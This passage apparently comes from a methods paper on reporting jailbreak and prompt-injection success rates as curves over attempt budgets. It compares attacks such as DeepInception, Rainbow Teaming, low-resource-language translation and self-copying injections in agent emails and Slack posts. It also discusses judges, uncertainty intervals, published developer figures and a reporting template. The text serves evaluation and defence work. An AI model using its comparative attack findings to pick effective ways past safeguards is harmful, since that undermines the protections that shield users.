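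Success rates at a large budget can also hide differences in how much effort an attack needs. Tamber et al. found that a stronger attack, which uses gradients to choose which words to swap, had a 100% success rate on all 17 versions of the retriever. The average number of steps ranged from 15.8 to 24.3, so the hardest version to break took about 50% more steps than the easiest. He et al. found a similar pattern with jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B. Random variations and the Rainbow Teaming attack both succeeded on 96.0% of requests within 100 calls, but random variations needed 27.4 calls on average and Rainbow Teaming needed 17.9.

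Budgets also differ within a single table of results. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks that generated between one and 25 responses from the target per request, and they warn that the comparison is unequal. Two attacks swapped ranks on Vicuna 7B when both were limited to five responses. With only 50 requests, a success rate near 64% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, but the reversal was too large to be explained by chance in which requests were chosen. Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment only once and do not claim statistical significance.

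Readers also face attackers with different attack budgets. A provider that suspends accounts quickly might care most about success within ten attempts, while a company whose agent reads thousands of web pages should look at success over 100 attempts or more.

### What plain repetition would have achieved

A success-versus-budget curve for an attack is hard to interpret without one for the unaltered request. Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending each original request as many times as the attack is allowed, with the same settings, and publishing both results. Otherwise a reader cannot tell how much of the attack's success comes from its wording rather than from repeated tries.

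In one evaluation on Vicuna 7B, 24% of unaltered requests got a harmful answer with a single response. DeepInception, an attack that wraps a request in layers of fiction, succeeded on 32% with one response and 66% with five. The evaluation did not test the unaltered requests with five responses. If attempts are independent, their success rate with five would have been between 24%, if the same requests always succeed, and 1 − 0.76⁵, or 75%, if all requests are equally hard. So the attack's 66% could be far better than plain repetition or slightly worse.

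On Llama 2 7B, plain repetition reached 50% with 100 responses, compared with 0% for a single response. An attack that reached 50% with 100 responses under the same judge would look impressive against the single-response baseline but would do no better than repetition. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend keeping the outcome for every request, so that readers can see which ones fail without an attack.

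### Objections and replies

Extra compute is the weakest objection to reporting these curves when attempts are independent. If the evaluator records the attempt at which each request first succeeded, 100 attempts give the success rate at every budget from 1 to 100. He et al. define their curves this way. Attacks such as Auto-PGD need a separate run for each length because their schedules depend on the total number of steps. Runs of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps together still take only 11% more steps than the longest run alone.

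Human labour can cost more, because people have to read the flagged responses. If they reject the first one, any real success comes at a later attempt, so an evaluator who stopped at the first flag has to resume the attack or leave a gap in the curve.

The order of attempts also affects the curve. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of the eight fixed templates that He and colleagues tested succeeded on 62% of requests by itself, and all eight together reached 95.5%. An evaluator who started with a weaker template would draw a curve that began lower but still ended at 95.5%. An attacker who expects only five calls would also choose a different strategy from one who expects 100. The small-budget points of a curve taken from one long run can therefore underestimate the success rate of a short attack.

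A deeper objection is that a curve describes an attack, while readers want to know about the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, tree search and random variations swapped places as the number of calls grew. A defender has little reason to care which of them ranks higher, because ReNeLLM succeeded on 99.0% of requests with an average of 2.5 calls. Evaluators can plot the highest success rate that any tested attack reached at each budget. That line describes the model better than any single attack's curve does, though a new attack could raise it. It will also be slightly too high for the tested attacks if the evaluator runs many of them on few requests, because the maximum tends to pick out lucky results.

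A regulator or company deciding on a release needs a yes or a no. A curve alone doesn't provide one, and people can point to whichever part of it supports the answer they prefer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a related complaint about Anthropic's biology tests. The newest model scored somewhat higher than the last without triggering the next level of concern, and Mowshowitz asks what score would have triggered it. An evaluator can answer the same question for attack success by naming a pass mark before the test, such as "no attack succeeds on more than 5% of requests within 100 calls". The rest of the curve then shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of 100 calls.

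Single numbers are also easier to rank than curves. If two models' curves don't cross, any shared budget gives the same ranking, and a one-column table would be enough. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the budget, even if the report gives only one number.

A smooth curve can look more certain than its data justify. Every point comes from the same requests, so an unusually easy set raises the whole curve. He and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by drawing whole requests at random from the original list, with repeats allowed, until they have a new list of the same length, then recomputing the entire curve. Doing this many times gives a band around the original curve. At a 50% success rate, the margin is about 7 percentage points either way for 200 requests and 14 for 50.

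Two formulas that fit the same data can give very different forecasts beyond the largest budget tested, so a published curve should end at that budget. If the evaluator adds a forecast, it should be a separate line, with its method and error range stated.

The choice of judge can affect measured success more than the budget does. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates each request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani. It was the best of their eight attacks, with 144 successes in 150 cases, when they judged responses with a list of refusal phrases, but the worst, with four successes, when a language model applied written scoring rules. They read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A success-versus-budget curve based on the phrase list would rise towards 100% but be almost useless for measuring whether the attack works.

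Their other judge may also have a weakness, because the same language model wrote the prompts for a persuasion-based attack and later scored the responses. That attack had the highest success rate under this judge, 52.7%, but its rate under a trained classifier was 6.7%. The difference may come from how the two judges define success, but Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a final judge that played no part in the attack.

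### Shorter forms

An abstract or product page may not have room for a plot, but it should at least give the budget alongside the success rate, as in "21% within 100 calls". It must also state how successes are counted, because a rate per attempt and a rate per request can differ enormously.

Two or three reference budgets give much more information. Suppose The Decoder had reported Opus 4.5's results only at one and 100 attempts, 4.7% and 63%. If attempts are independent, those two figures confine the success rate at ten attempts to a range. Write S(N) for the share of cases still unbroken after N attempts. S(N) is an average of terms (1 − p)ᴺ, one per case, and its logarithm can only fall more slowly as N grows. It follows that

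S(1)¹⁰ ≤ S(10) ≤ S(1)^(10/11) · S(100)^(1/11)

With S(1) = 0.953 and S(100) = 0.37, this puts success at ten attempts between 13% and 38%, and the measured 33.6% is near the top of that range. If the test ran to 100 attempts, the evaluator already has the figure for ten, so omitting it saves no compute and leaves the reader with a 25-point range. Budgets spaced by factors of ten suit most purposes, because success often grows by a similar amount with each tenfold increase.

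Assessments can also reverse the axes and report the budget an attacker needs to reach a set success rate. He and colleagues use thresholds of 30%, 60% and 90%. On Llama-3.1-8B, six of the attacks that rely on a second model reached 60% within 100 calls, and three reached 90%. This form suits comparisons of attacker effort because the result is in calls, operations or dollars, like the compute to 50% risk on a risk-compute curve. It works badly for robust models. If no attack reaches 30% within 100 calls, every entry is "more than 100 calls", and the reader can't tell a 25% success rate from 0%. A threshold of 1% or 5% would be more useful there, though estimating such low rates takes more requests, since 1% of 200 requests is only two successes.

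A fourth possibility is the average number of calls used, which separated the two attacks that tied at 96.0%. The average only makes sense alongside the success rate, because He and colleagues count a failed request as the full 100 calls. An attack that always succeeds on the 100th call therefore has the same average as one that never succeeds.

### What developers publish now

Anthropic has published prompt injection results at more than one attempt count for several models. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's computer-use rates at one and 200 attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a success rate of 0.1% for a single attempt and near zero for 100, on a benchmark of 19 scenarios that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the card for Claude Fable 5, gives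 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario.

OpenAI's results have reached readers mostly as single rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, and more often when the attacks arrived through tools and outside content. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives scores of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna against instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages. Cross took these scores from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. The table converts the scores to failure rates.

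| Model and test | Attack success | Budget given | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% | 1, 10 and 100 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use without added safeguards | 17.8%, 78.6% | 1 and 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 19 scenarios | 0.1%, near zero | 1 and 100 attempts | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
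| Claude Fable 5, coding | 0.41% | 200 attempts per scenario | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 2.0% | 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks | about 0.05% | one rate | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol, indirect attacks | 2.87% | one rate | Cross |
| GPT-6 Luna, indirect attacks | 4.20% | one rate | Cross |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. Even the rows for Anthropic's models use budgets of 1, 10, 15, 100 and 200 attempts, and no budget appears in all of them. Tracking the company's progress across releases would require the same test at the same budgets each time.

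A second point narrows the estimate for Mythos Preview. Given 0.1% success on one attempt, success after 100 could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 9.5%. The reported figure for 100 attempts is near the bottom of that range, so the rare successes were concentrated in a few cases. The range for GPT-6 Sol remains wide. If 2.87% is its single-attempt rate, success could be anywhere from 2.87% to 25% after ten independent attempts, and as high as 95% after 100.

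The Fable 5 figure of 0.41% has a stated budget of 200 attempts but is still ambiguous. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, coding agents were very hard to hijack. If it is the share of all attempts that succeeded, the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts could be anywhere from 0.41% to 56%. The comparison with Opus 4.8, at 2.09%, is ambiguous in the same way.

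Sometimes the reader needs the single-attempt rate. Cross describes tests in which OpenAI's red team found prompt injections that copied themselves into an agent's email replies, files and Slack posts, where other agents could read them. Suppose each agent that reads the text has a 2.87% chance of being hijacked. The attack then grows, on average, if each hijacked agent exposes more than 35 others. This calculation requires the success rate per exposure, not the rate of success within 100 attempts on one agent.

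Some comparisons are made in words, without numbers. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. The summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 likewise gives only a ranking. The body of that card covers coding, computer use and browser use separately, and results for Opus 4.6 differed greatly between coding and computer use. A summary could include a small table with a row for each setting and a column for each reference budget.

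### A reporting template

Nguyen and colleagues list the records another researcher would need to check a result, including the exact requests, the model's version and settings, every prompt and response in order, failed calls and retries, and the decision that stopped the search. Evaluators should count calls to the target, to the attacker's own models and to the judge separately. Nguyen and colleagues also distinguish 100 responses to one request from 100 repetitions of the whole test. Only repeating the whole test shows how much the final figure varies from run to run.

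The next table condenses this into a form that fits on a page, filled in with invented values for two kinds of system.

| Item | Language model behind an online service | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Within 100 calls per attack, at least one of three attacks succeeded on 27% of 200 requests | Robust accuracy of 51.4% after about 11,700 passes per surviving image |
| Threat model | An outsider with an ordinary account who needs one useful answer to a forbidden request | An attacker with the weights who may change each pixel value by up to 8 |
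| Attacks | Plain repetition, random variations, and rewriting by a named 7-billion-parameter model | AutoAttack, then ten restarts of an attack adapted to the defence |
| Unit | Calls to the target, with the attacker's own model calls listed separately | Forward and backward passes |
| Curve | Success at 1, 10 and 100 calls, in the table below | 54.9% after 200 passes, 51.6% after 2,000, 51.5% after 9,700, 51.4% after 11,700 |
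| Stopping rule | 100 calls, fixed before the test because the provider suspends accounts at about that point; no early stop after a success | The full list of attacks, fixed before the test |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 21% to 34%, from the choice of requests; no forecast past 100 calls | 1 point either way, from the choice of 10,000 images; no certificate, so the true figure may be lower |
| Judge | A named model flagged 61 requests, and two people who did not know which attack was used confirmed 54 | None; a separate program checked the labels and the perturbation bound |

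The curve for the language model, again with invented values, needs five rows.

| Attack | 1 call | 10 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request, repeated | 0.5% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Random variations | 1% | 7% | 21% |
| Rewriting | 3% | 14% | 18% |
| Any of the three, with that many calls each | 4% | 17% | 27% |
| 95% interval for the row above | 2% to 8% | 12% to 23% | 21% to 34% |

Rewriting is the better attack at ten calls, random variations are better at 100, and both do far better than plain repetition. A provider that suspends accounts after ten calls can use the middle column without a new test, provided the attacker can't open more accounts. The human check matters most in the last column, because three attacks with 100 calls on each of 200 requests produce 60,000 responses. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000 would raise about 60 false alarms,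 compared with 54 requests with a confirmed success.
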